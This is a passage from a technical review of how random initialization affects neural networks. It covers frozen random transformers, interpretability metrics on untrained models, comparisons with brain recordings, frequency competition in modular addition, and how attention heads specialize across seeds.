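| Decimal addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training only the unembedding, which makes the transformer a random-feature model, worked worst. On modular addition, the network memorized 48% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Training only the embeddings was enough for three of the four tasks. So the random interior was much more useful when the embeddings feeding into it were trained.

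Accuracy also depended on width. With a width of 16, the random transformers reached only 1.3% on modular addition and 26.6% on decimal addition, while fully trained transformers of that width reached 97.2% and 67.5%. Attention also affected accuracy. When Zhong and Andreas replaced it with a plain sum over earlier tokens, accuracy was 17.7% on the needle task and 26.4% on decimal addition.

Some of the resulting mechanisms resembled those in fully trained models. On the needle task, a first-layer head attended from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attended from the final marker to the matching value. The two heads worked together essentially as a previous-token head and an induction head, although the weights in both were random.

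Zhong and Andreas attribute this to what they call subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings confine the network's activity to a few directions where the random layers happen to compute something useful. On modular addition, the ten most important directions accounted for 64% of the variation in activity after the first layer, compared with only 3% for the ten most active units. The useful computation was therefore spread over many units, unlike a strong ticket, which consists of particular connections.

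Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training. This is true in the sense that the frozen layers carry out the necessary steps when given suitable inputs. But the embeddings, like the mask of a strong lottery ticket, are trained on the task, and they contain between 90,000 and 630,000 adjustable numbers. The networks solved the tasks consistently across initializations, which suggests that the ability comes from the architecture and width, and that training finds an encoding to suit whatever random weights are there. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training uses the same mechanisms.

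### Where a random interior falls short

The same study found that random transformers are much worse at memorizing than fully trained ones. In one test, the network had to memorize a random value for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained transformer with a width of 128 memorized 80.5% of them, and a random one memorized 4.5%. The random transformer had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored only 0.41 bits in each, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained one. Because no rule generates the values, the network has to store them in the weights that training can change.

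Language modelling needs both memorized facts and procedures. On a collection of simple children's stories, the best fully trained models reached a loss of 1.35, equivalent to choosing among about 4 equally likely tokens at each step. A random transformer of width 512 reached 2.64, or about 14 tokens. This roughly matched a fully trained transformer of width 32, which had less than a tenth as many trainable weights. Adding more random layers did not help, and two layers gave a lower loss than four. The random transformer wrote mostly grammatical stories that stayed on topic but often made little sense, with sentences such as "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower."

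Zhong and Andreas also trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate other, smaller random transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. This fits their explanation, since a computation that needs many directions at once is less likely to be available in a random network.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) compared a pretrained block of six transformer layers with a randomly initialized one of the same width. The pretrained block came from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, a language model trained only on text. Bektursun froze both blocks and trained about 6 million weights around each on sequences of bits.

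One task was to predict a cellular automaton called Rule 90, a row of cells that each hold a zero or a one. A cell's next value is one if exactly one of its two neighbors is one. On sequences of length 20, the network with Gemma layers got 0.02% of the bits wrong. Two random transformers with different seeds got 46% and 49% wrong, where guessing gives 50%. Their loss stayed at the level of guessing throughout 50,000 training steps.

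An LSTM, an older type of sequence network, with a similar number of trainable weights learned the task without pretraining, getting 6.6% of the bits wrong. The random transformers partly learned two other tasks, but less well than the network with Gemma layers. At length 30, they got about 30% of bits wrong when copying a sequence and 38% wrong in binary addition, compared with 18% and 21% for the network with Gemma layers.

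The contrast was larger in a simulated robot task with two cubes. Runs with a single frozen Gemma layer averaged a 60% success rate, compared with about 1% for the same layer with random weights. The Gemma results varied widely, and one of the three runs failed completely.

Bektursun's results are hard to reconcile with Zhong and Andreas's perfect scores. The interface may explain the difference. Zhong and Andreas trained a separate list of numbers for each token and each position, whereas Bektursun fed the bits through a linear encoder, which may offer less control over what the frozen layers receive. The tasks and training settings also differed, and two random seeds from a single study are limited evidence. Still, the results show that a simple rule is not always easy to learn with a wide random transformer. The pretrained layers evidently contained something reusable that the random layers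 lacked, even though neither had processed such data before.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Researchers usually look for learned structure by examining a network's activations, and sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for this. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations $x$ at one layer and approximates it as

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are fixed directions and all but a few of the $z_j$ are zero for any given input. There are many more directions than entries in $x$, often tens of thousands. Each $z_j$ is called a latent, and the hope is that it stands for one recognizable concept, such as legal terms or expressions of time.

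Nobody can inspect that many latents by hand, so researchers have automated the work. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. More accurate predictions give the latent a higher interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on the transformer having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with the same model at its initial weights and with versions in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they also gave each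 token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so that the network had no consistent information about which word it was reading.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This agrees with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

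A random transformer can score well because its activations still reflect the words in the text. Every occurrence of "river" starts from the same embedding, and the random layers transform it without erasing it. Suppose the embeddings are already sparse combinations of some underlying features, so that $x = Dz$ with only a few nonzero entries in $z$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

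$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sparse combination of the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs, in small artificial examples, that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs. They do not say which of the two effects matters more in transformers.

The latents of trained and random models differed in how specific they were to single words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models it stayed low, and latents tended to respond to only one or a few words. A latent that responds only to "river" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

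Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the directions $d_j$ stayed at random values. In another, the weights that determine which latents are active stayed random. In a third, the directions could change during training, but their cosine with the random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8.

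The third version came close to a normal autoencoder on every measure. Its average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90, and it explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. It did about as well when the experimenters used latents to change facts in the model's answers, such as which country Paris is in. However, a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variation. With random activation weights, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

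Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many of them autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features that generated them.

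A high interpretability score shows only that a short description predicts when a latent is active. Training may have given the network that concept, but the concept could also be a simple property of the text that random layers preserve, or a chance match, since an autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents will match some concepts by chance. To attribute a feature to training, researchers need to show that it is absent or weaker in a random version of the same network. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

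### Untrained networks and brain recordings

Neuroscientists use a similar comparison to ask why artificial networks resemble brains. They record brain activity in people looking at pictures or listening to speech, give a network the same material, and test how well its activations predict the recordings. If an untrained network's activations predict them as well as a trained network's, the resemblance must come from the architecture or the material.

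In *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024), seven young epilepsy patients watched films while electrodes inside their brains recorded activity. The researchers predicted these recordings from a range of vision, language and combined models, each in a trained and a random version. Of 1,090 electrodes, 498 had a signal that at least one model could predict. The researchers compared the two kinds of model directly at 278 of these, and the trained models did better at every one. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was higher by 0.107. At another 120 electrodes, a trained model won by default because no other model passed the initial filter. (These two groups fall 100 short of the 498.)

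Untrained language models have predicted brain activity surprisingly well in some studies. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found that training improved these predictions by only about 50% on average, so the untrained models achieved around two thirds of the trained score.

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, tested language models on brain scans of 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. All their untrained models predicted the scans better than chance, but an untrained LSTM did no better than a table that assigned a fixed random vector to each word. Both reached an average correlation of about 0.063. Untrained transformers did worse than the table.

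The table only distinguishes one word from another and contains no information about grammar, meaning or context. But the same common words occur in both the part of the story used to fit the predictions and the part used to test them. If the brain responds similarly each time the listener hears "the", a consistent label for "the" is enough to predict part of the response. Untrained transformers mix each word with its neighbors, which makes the label less consistent and would explain their lower scores. Pasquiou and colleagues infer from this that repeated words account for most of what untrained models capture, although they did not test the inference by removing the repetitions.

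Training added about 0.045 to the correlation for both GPT-2 and BERT, another transformer. The brain regions where training brought the largest gains overlapped by only 18% with those that untrained models predicted best. The gains were concentrated in regions that seem to combine words in context, so training did more than strengthen an existing match.

Untrained networks appeared to do better in comparisons with early visual cortex. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared small convolutional networks with brain scans of three people looking at 720 photographs. It measured how much the responses to each pair of photographs differed, in the brain and in the network, and correlated the two sets of differences. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, the correlation was 0.053 for an untrained network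 and 0.022 for a trained one. In LOC, a later area involved in recognizing objects, the trained network had the higher correlation.

Leutenegger had tested the trained network on images 224 pixels wide, although it had learned from images 32 pixels wide. A follow-up, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found that the gap in V1 disappeared when the test images were also 32 pixels wide. This pointed to a mismatch in resolution, but a simple mismatch would not explain why two larger networks trained on images 224 pixels wide also matched V1 best at low resolution. A score of 0.053 also means little, because the follow-up found that the average brightness of each photograph, a single number, scored 0.054.

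In November 2026, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* traced the untrained networks' advantage mainly to how the analysis had normalized the brain data. A scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture. Unless the analysis subtracts this common profile, two photographs that both evoke a strong response look similar, whatever they show, because the profile dominates both responses. The comparison then measures mostly the overall strength of the responses. Overall strength also dominated the untrained network's activations, more than it did the trained network's, so the untrained network appeared to match the brain better, but both networks predicted the strength of the brain's responses about equally well.

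Subtracting the common profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then tested the explanation on a second dataset, with scans of eight people. With that dataset's standard normalization, the trained network was ahead in all eight. Leutenegger predicted that leaving the common profile in would reverse this, and it did, giving the untrained network a lead of 0.116. Removing the effect of response strength from both sides eliminated that lead. With another measure of distance, the untrained network kept a small, unexplained lead in the first dataset but not in the second.

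Leutenegger also predicted each voxel's response directly from the networks' activations, a method that the common profile does not affect. The trained network predicted responses better than the untrained one in both datasets, at every level of spatial detail. In V1, however, a simple description of each photograph's brightness and contrast predicted them better than either network did.

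## Modular addition: predicting what each neuron will learn

In modular addition, a small arithmetic task, a neuron's initial weights are enough to predict what it will learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule for this prediction and proves it under simplified conditions. Strong tickets and frozen transformers, by contrast, need a search before their random weights become useful, and nobody can tell from the weights alone what the search will find.

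The task is modular addition, which Zhong and Andreas also gave their random transformers. With a divisor of $p = 23$, the sum 17 + 9 = 26 becomes 3, as on a clock with 23 hours. He and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on all 529 pairs of inputs. Neuron $m$ has an input weight $\theta_m[x]$ for each of the 23 numbers and an output weight $\xi_m[j]$ for each of the 23 possible answers. The network's score for answer $j$ is

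$$\sum_{m=1}^{512} \xi_m[j]\;\sigma\big(\theta_m[x] + \theta_m[y]\big).$$

In most of the experiments, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while most of the theory uses a $\sigma$ that squares its input, which makes the mathematics easier.

After training, the weights of every neuron form two waves:

$$\theta_m[j] = \alpha\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{23}j + \phi\right), \qquad \xi_m[j] = \beta\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{23}j + \psi\right).$$

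The frequency $k$ is the number of cycles the wave completes over the 23 numbers. There are only 11 distinct frequencies, because a wave with $23-k$ cycles looks just like one with $k$ at whole numbers. The magnitudes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the heights of the waves, and the phases $\phi$ and $\psi$ are how far they are shifted. In every neuron, the output phase ends up twice the input phase, $\psi = 2\phi$.

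### Why the neurons become waves

Let $\omega = 2\pi k/23$. Leaving out the magnitude, a neuron that squares its input computes

$$\big(\cos(\omega x + \phi) + \cos(\omega y + \phi)\big)^2 = 2\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\big[1 + \cos(\omega(x+y) + 2\phi)\big].$$

The last term is a wave in the sum $x+y$ that repeats every 23 steps, so it has the same value for 26 as for 3. Its phase is $2\phi$. If the output wave has the same phase, multiplying the two waves gives a term $\cos(\omega(x+y-j))$, which is largest when $j$ is the correct answer.

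The multiplication also produces unwanted terms that depend on $\phi$. These cancel when the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread phases. Two false peaks remain, at $2x$ and $2y$, but they are lower than the true one. For 3 + 7, the correct answer 10 gets a score of 10.5, the answers 6 and 14 get 4.75, and all others get −1, all multiplied by a common factor that grows during training.

This explanation assumes a squaring activation, but it also fits networks trained with ReLU. Replacing ReLU with squaring or the absolute value after training left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with $x$ or $x^3$ reduced accuracy to about 4%, which is chance. ReLU is half $x$ plus half $|x|$, and the $x$ half cancels across the neurons.

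### The initial weights as a mixture of frequencies

We can write any list of 23 numbers exactly as a constant plus 11 waves, one at each frequency:

$$\theta_m[j] = \alpha_m^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{11} \alpha_m^k \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{23}j + \phi_m^k\right).$$

The output weights can be decomposed in the same way. A neuron with random weights therefore starts with a component at each of the 11 frequencies, and each component has two magnitudes and two phases. During training, one component comes to dominate the others.

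The phases of a component are misaligned by

$$D = (2\phi - \psi) \bmod 2\pi,$$

measured the shorter way round the circle, so that $D$ lies between 0 and $\pi$. A component with $D = 0$ already has the phase relationship found in trained neurons.

When all the weights are small, the network gives almost the same probability to every answer, whatever the individual neurons do, so the gradient for one neuron hardly depends on the others. Within a neuron, components with different frequencies don't affect each other either, because the product of two waves with different frequencies sums to zero over the 23 numbers. So each of the 512 × 11 components develops on its own, at least early in training.

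It helps to picture a wave as an arrow whose length is the magnitude and whose angle is the phase. Since the neuron's activity contains a wave in $x+y$ with phase $2\phi$, gradient descent adds a little of that wave to the output weights. In the picture, it adds a short arrow at angle $2\phi$ to an arrow at angle $\psi$. The part of the short arrow that points along the existing one makes it longer, in proportion to $\cos D$. The sideways part turns it towards $2\phi$, in proportion to $\sin D$. The input wave changes in a similar way, with its phase turning in the opposite direction. Together, with $D$ measured between 0 and $\pi$, this gives

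$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta + \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

A well-aligned component grows quickly, and its growth and alignment both speed up as it gets larger. If $D$ is above $\pi/2$, the cosine is negative and the component shrinks until its phases have turned far enough to bring $D$ below $\pi/2$. Nearly all components would align eventually, but the late ones are still tiny when the first starts growing rapidly. The frequencies don't interfere with one another, so they compete only in the sense that one outgrows the rest.

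### A worked example

Suppose a neuron has just three components, and all their magnitudes start equal. The last column shows how much, according to the equations above, each output magnitude has grown by the time the fastest has grown a hundredfold.

| Component | $\phi$ | $\psi$ | $2\phi - \psi$ | Misalignment $D$ | $\cos D$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 7 times |
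| Second | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 100 times |
| Third | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 13 times |

The second component comes to dominate because it has the smallest misalignment. Its early lead is modest, since the third component has grown about sixfold by the time the second has grown tenfold. Most of the gap opens up later.

Alignment determines the outcome only when the initial magnitudes are similar. In these equations, the third component would overtake the second if both of its initial magnitudes were more than about 5% larger. The magnitudes in ordinary random weights vary far more than that, so a useful prediction has to account for both magnitude and alignment.

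In an illustrated account of the work, He and colleagues follow all 11 components of one neuron. The frequency 7 component started with the smallest misalignment and outgrew the others after about 1,000 steps. They also varied a component's initial magnitude and misalignment and mapped its size after a fixed amount of training. Components that started large and well aligned ended up largest. These results agree with the equations, but they don't show how often the prediction holds across all 512 neurons.

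### What the proof covers

The proof applies to a network that squares its inputs, starts from very small weights and trains on the complete table of sums in infinitely small steps. It also assumes that all the components of a neuron start with equal magnitudes. The component with the smallest initial misalignment then comes to dominate with high probability, in a time roughly proportional to $\log p$ divided by the product of $p$ and the initial magnitude. The proof also shows that components that start better aligned stay larger than worse-aligned ones throughout training.

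The evidence for the role of magnitude therefore comes from the experiments and a companion result. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written by most of the same team, proves that among components whose phases are already aligned, the one with the largest initial magnitude wins. The paper also extends part of the theory from modular addition to every finite group, meaning any finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Each neuron again learns a single basic pattern, the counterpart of a frequency.

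For ReLU, the evidence is mostly experimental. Trained ReLU neurons have one dominant frequency and aligned phases, but the analysis of how they get there starts with neurons that already contain only one frequency. Training then adds small components at multiples of that frequency. He and colleagues proved that, for large $p$, the push towards a multiple $r$ weakens as $1/r^2$, so it is about a ninth as strong for the third multiple. This makes it plausible that the same competition takes place with ReLU, but doesn't prove it.

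Squaring is the easiest activation to analyze, but it is not the best one for training. A few neurons with well-aligned phases can grow so fast that they dominate the output while the others lag behind, which makes training unstable.

He et al. describe the trained network as "entirely determined by the random initialization", which is true of any run with no other source of randomness. Their rule also predicts part of the outcome, because a short calculation on a neuron's own initial weights gives the frequency it will learn.

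### What the task settles and what the initial weights settle

The wave-like form of the solution comes from the task, and other architectures learn it too. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) found it in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. Earlier work had found it in one-layer transformers.

We can also predict, without looking at the weights, that all 11 frequencies will appear. Each neuron is about equally likely to end up with any of them, so 512 neurons give about 47 per frequency, and the chance that any frequency is missing is below one in $10^{20}$. In idealized networks with 128 neurons of fixed size, having more frequencies reduced the loss from 1.64 with one to 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11.

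The initial weights determine which frequency each neuron learns, and the task does not require any particular assignment. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a strong version of this for ReLU networks with separate weights for the two inputs. Whatever nonzero frequencies the units are assigned, if their input phases are random and their output phases are set to match, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches one as the number of units grows. Someone who knows only the architecture and the task has a 1 in 11 chance of guessing a particular neuron's frequency.

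How much the initial weights determine depends on how the network receives its inputs. He and colleagues gave each number its own input, which treats all frequencies alike. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyzes a network that receives each number as a list of values in which some frequencies are stronger than others. This network learns the frequencies one at a time, from strongest to weakest, so the order depends on the encoding and not on the seed.

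### Incomplete data and grokking

The theory requires training on the complete table, but networks usually learn from only part of the possible data. He and colleagues also trained networks on 75% of the pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. This produced grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later does well on new ones.

By about step 2,200, the network had learned all the training pairs but got only about 70% of the others right. Those it got right were mostly pairs it had seen in reverse order, such as 9 + 17 when it had trained on 17 + 9. One frequency had already begun to dominate in each neuron, though this was not yet visible in the accuracy on new pairs. Smaller components at other frequencies remained because, with some pairs missing from training, the waves did not cancel exactly. Weight decay then removed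 many of these components, and accuracy on new pairs rose to about 95% by step 10,000.

### Competition across a whole network

In He and colleagues' network, each neuron can learn its frequency independently of the others. The frequencies are less independent when all neurons share a trained embedding of the numbers. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a network of this kind with two hidden layers and strong weight decay. Each frequency corresponds to a way of arranging the numbers around a circle in the embedding. A random embedding contains faint traces of all the circles, but usually only three to five survive training.

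To see how much the initial embedding determines, Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the data. A circle's strength in the initial embedding correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. But the strongest circles did not always survive, so the initial embedding did not fully determine the outcome.

The experimenters then changed the initial embeddings directly. When they made an arbitrary circle much stronger than the rest, it survived in nearly every run, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely survived. This is good evidence that initial strength causes survival. In another test, they left only two circles with appreciable strength. The stronger one always survived, but training sometimes revived a circle that had started with almost no strength.

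A simple classifier that used a circle's initial strength and its growth over the first few steps distinguished the circles that survived from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. Predicting that every circle will die could be about as accurate. With $p = 59$, a value Ding and colleagues used, there are 29 circles, so if three to five survive, that prediction is right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the classifier was tested on a more balanced sample, the correlation and the direct interventions are much stronger evidence.

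Part of the uncertainty may come from interactions between circles. One circle was not enough to solve the task, two still left a high loss, and three brought it close to zero. Whether a circle survives can therefore depend on which others are growing. Weight decay also matters, because without it all the circles survived and the network failed to generalize.

### Predictions beyond modular addition

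*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis et al., 2026) proves a similar result under more realistic training conditions but for an even simpler task. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and has to learn a linear function, which depends on a single direction in the input. Training adjusts both layers, using one randomly chosen example at a time.

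Two units are enough for this, one pointing along the direction and one pointing the opposite way, because $\max(0,t) - \max(0,-t) = t$. With four or more units, infinitely many other exact solutions exist, including some whose units point in other directions. Tsikouras and colleagues proved that if the initial weights are small enough, training still brings every unit close to one of the original two directions, and the sign of the unit's initial output weight determines which one.

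The initial weights also determine how the work is divided among units that point the same way. Let $a$ be a unit's initial output weight, and let $b$ be the part of its initial input weights that points in its eventual direction. The unit's share of the work is then approximately proportional to

$$\left(\frac{|a| + b}{2}\right)^2.$$

For example, if two units both have $|a| = 1$, but one has $b = 0.5$ and the other $b = -0.5$, the first ends up contributing about nine times as much to the output. Tsikouras and colleagues' numerical experiments reproduced the predicted split. The guarantee holds for almost any random order of the examples if the learning rate is small enough, so here noise from the data order does not erase the influence of the initial weights.

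Both rules require knowing the form of the solution beforehand. One has to know that waves are the right components to measure in order to predict a neuron's frequency, and the target direction in order to predict a unit's share. Bebchuk and Shavit's rules for finding tickets in small logical networks had the same limitation.

Researchers do not appear to have tested the frequency rule in larger models. *Assign and Add* (2026) comes somewhat closer, using a model trained on arithmetic that involves both assigning values and adding them. One unit in the model's second layer closely matched the pattern expected for frequency 11, so single-frequency units can also form in a model that does more than add two numbers. The study did not examine whether the unit's initial weights had favored that frequency. Testing the rule in a language model would be much harder, because nobody has a complete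 list of possible features to measure the initial weights against, and the neurons may influence one another from early in training.

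## Where attention heads specialize across random seeds

A few kinds of attention head are easy to recognize in any trained transformer, so researchers can compare where they form across seeds without a complete list of the features a language model might learn. The two best-studied kinds are previous-token heads and induction heads, which work together to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text.

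### How an induction head depends on a previous-token head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use the sequence A 0 B 1 A as an example. The next token should be 0, because 0 followed A the first time. Two heads can work this out together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At the second position, which holds 0, it adds the information that the previous token was A.
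2. In a later layer, an induction head at the fifth position looks for positions whose previous token matches the current one, A. The second position matches.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, 0, towards the output, which raises its score as the next token.

The second step relies on the first, because a token's embedding contains no information about its neighbors. Heads in the same layer read the same input and can't use each other's output, so the architecture requires the previous-token head to be in an earlier layer than the induction head for every seed.

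How much it settles depends on the number of layers. A two-layer transformer has only one pair of an earlier and a later layer, while Pythia-70M, with six layers, has 15 and Pythia-410M, with 24, has 276.

### Layers and head numbers in different runs

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on text four times, each with a different seed. Each layer had eight heads, numbered 0 to 7. The table shows which heads took on which function. A current-token head attends mainly to the token at its own position.

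| Run | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

Most of the other heads helped to predict common short phrases. All four runs developed the same kinds of head in the same layers. The induction heads could only have formed in the second layer because they need a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but this doesn't explain why the current-token head was always in the first. The head numbers show no pattern, as expected from permutation symmetry. The architecture and data also did not determine how many heads would share a function. Two runs had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two had one of each.

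Deeper models have more room for variation across seeds. Trott examined nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At 16 points in training, Trott gave the models ten English stories and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token. At every size, the highest share for any head rose sharply between about step 512 and step 2,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation in this highest share. In larger models, it rose slightly earlier and reached a higher level.

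The layer where previous-token heads formed was less consistent. In the 14-million-weight models, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across the four model sizes, Trott found only some evidence that these heads favored the middle layers.

The timing may be less uniform than it looks, because Pythia's developers saved no versions of the models between steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia's seeds change the batches as well as the initial weights, so the initial weights may not explain why a head moved from layer 3 to layer 4. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the models' predictions.

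### How identical heads come to differ

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes how attention heads specialize in a one-layer model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training sequence contains several tokens of random noise, one of which also contains a signal, and the network has to pick out that token. Each head scores the tokens using its own weights, and the network averages the heads' outputs. In one version of the task, part of the signal is the same in every sequence, while another part points randomly in one of two opposite directions. The heads can all find the constant part in the same way, but to use the part that varies, some heads have to look for one direction and some for the other.

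Attention heads with identical weights would stay identical under smooth gradient descent, like the identical units in ConstNet. Specialization must therefore come from small differences in the initial weights or noise from the random batches.

Sagitova and colleagues found that training has two phases. First, all the heads move together towards the constant part of the signal. Meanwhile, the small differences between them along the flipping direction grow exponentially. If $\delta_0$ is the initial difference and $r$ is a growth rate set by the data and the architecture, the difference after time $t$ is roughly

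$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{rt}, \qquad \text{so it reaches size } \delta^* \text{ at } \quad t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{\delta^*}{\delta_0}.$$

Suppose specialization becomes visible at $\delta^* = 1$. Starting from $\delta_0 = 0.01$, this takes $4.6/r$. Doubling $\delta_0$ to 0.02 reduces the time to $3.9/r$, only 15% less. The seed therefore has little effect on when the heads separate, but it can determine which head takes on which role.

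Trott's results for Pythia follow a similar pattern. If layers 3 and 4 suit previous-token heads about equally well, small differences could likewise determine which layer the heads form in, but a one-layer model can't be used to test this.

Even in the simple model, a head's initial direction does not always determine its final one. In runs with eight heads, the heads sometimes split unevenly between two directions at first, and some later switched to the other direction until the split was even. Predicting the outcome would require considering all the heads together.

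Singh and colleagues provide more direct evidence about initial weights. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences like A 0 B 1 A, where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the numbers for randomly assigned labels. They trained the full network and then, from the same initialization, trained it once for each of its eight second-layer heads with only that head switched on. Every head could learn the task alone, but at different speeds. Head 3 was the fastest, and in the full network it was also the first induction head to appear and the strongest.

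Head 3 was the fastest to learn when trained alone and the strongest in the full network. This suggests that the initial weights gave it an advantage, although the fastest and strongest heads would be the same by chance one time in eight. The order of the other heads did not match. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may have helped Head 1 learn sooner.

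In this network, all eight second-layer heads developed some induction behavior, so it would be misleading to call any one of them *the* induction head. After training, Head 3 alone solved 98% of the examples, and the other seven together solved just as many without it. Three previous-token heads supplied information to the induction heads, but they did not pair off with particular ones. A correct prediction that Head 3 would become the strongest would therefore describe only part of how the network performs the task.

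### How much data specialization takes

With too little training data, heads may not specialize at all. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this using the same simple task, but with a fixed set of $N$ training sequences. The outcome depends on the ratio $N/D$, where each token consists of $D$ numbers. Below a critical ratio, the solution with the lowest training loss uses the same attention pattern in both heads. Above it, the heads respond to opposite directions of the flipping signal, and the difference between them grows continuously from zero as the ratio increases.

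If the training objective only weakly penalizes large weights, there is also an intermediate range where the heads differ only because they have fitted accidental features of the training sequences, and neither has learned the flipping signal. Two heads with different attention patterns therefore may not have specialized in anything useful. When the signal has several parts of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one.

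Catteau and colleagues derived these results with a method from statistical physics. The method's assumptions remain unproven for this problem, but simulations agreed with the results. The growth rate $r$ determines when heads separate during training and, in a limiting case, also determines the critical amount of data.

They also trained small BERT models, with four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 text sequences, using five seeds for each size. They tested how often a single head's attention could identify the word on which another word depends grammatically. The best head's score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. The score also varied more between seeds near this range, so the seed may affect whether heads specialize when there is barely enough data. Induction heads may need a different amount of data than these grammar-tracking heads. The dataset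 size at which the score rose depended on the learning rate, because they evaluated each model at the point in training where it did best on held-out text.

### Predicting when induction heads form

For induction heads, the training settings alone give a good prediction of the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models on a billion tokens of web text with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of sequences in each update) and context sizes $L$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. They measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. From 35 models, they estimated that the number of updates before induction heads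 emerge is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{B^{0.37}\,L^{0.62}}.$$

Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the number of updates before the heads emerge by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. Because each update then processes twice as many tokens, the model has seen 55% more text by then with the doubled batch size and 30% more with the doubled context size.

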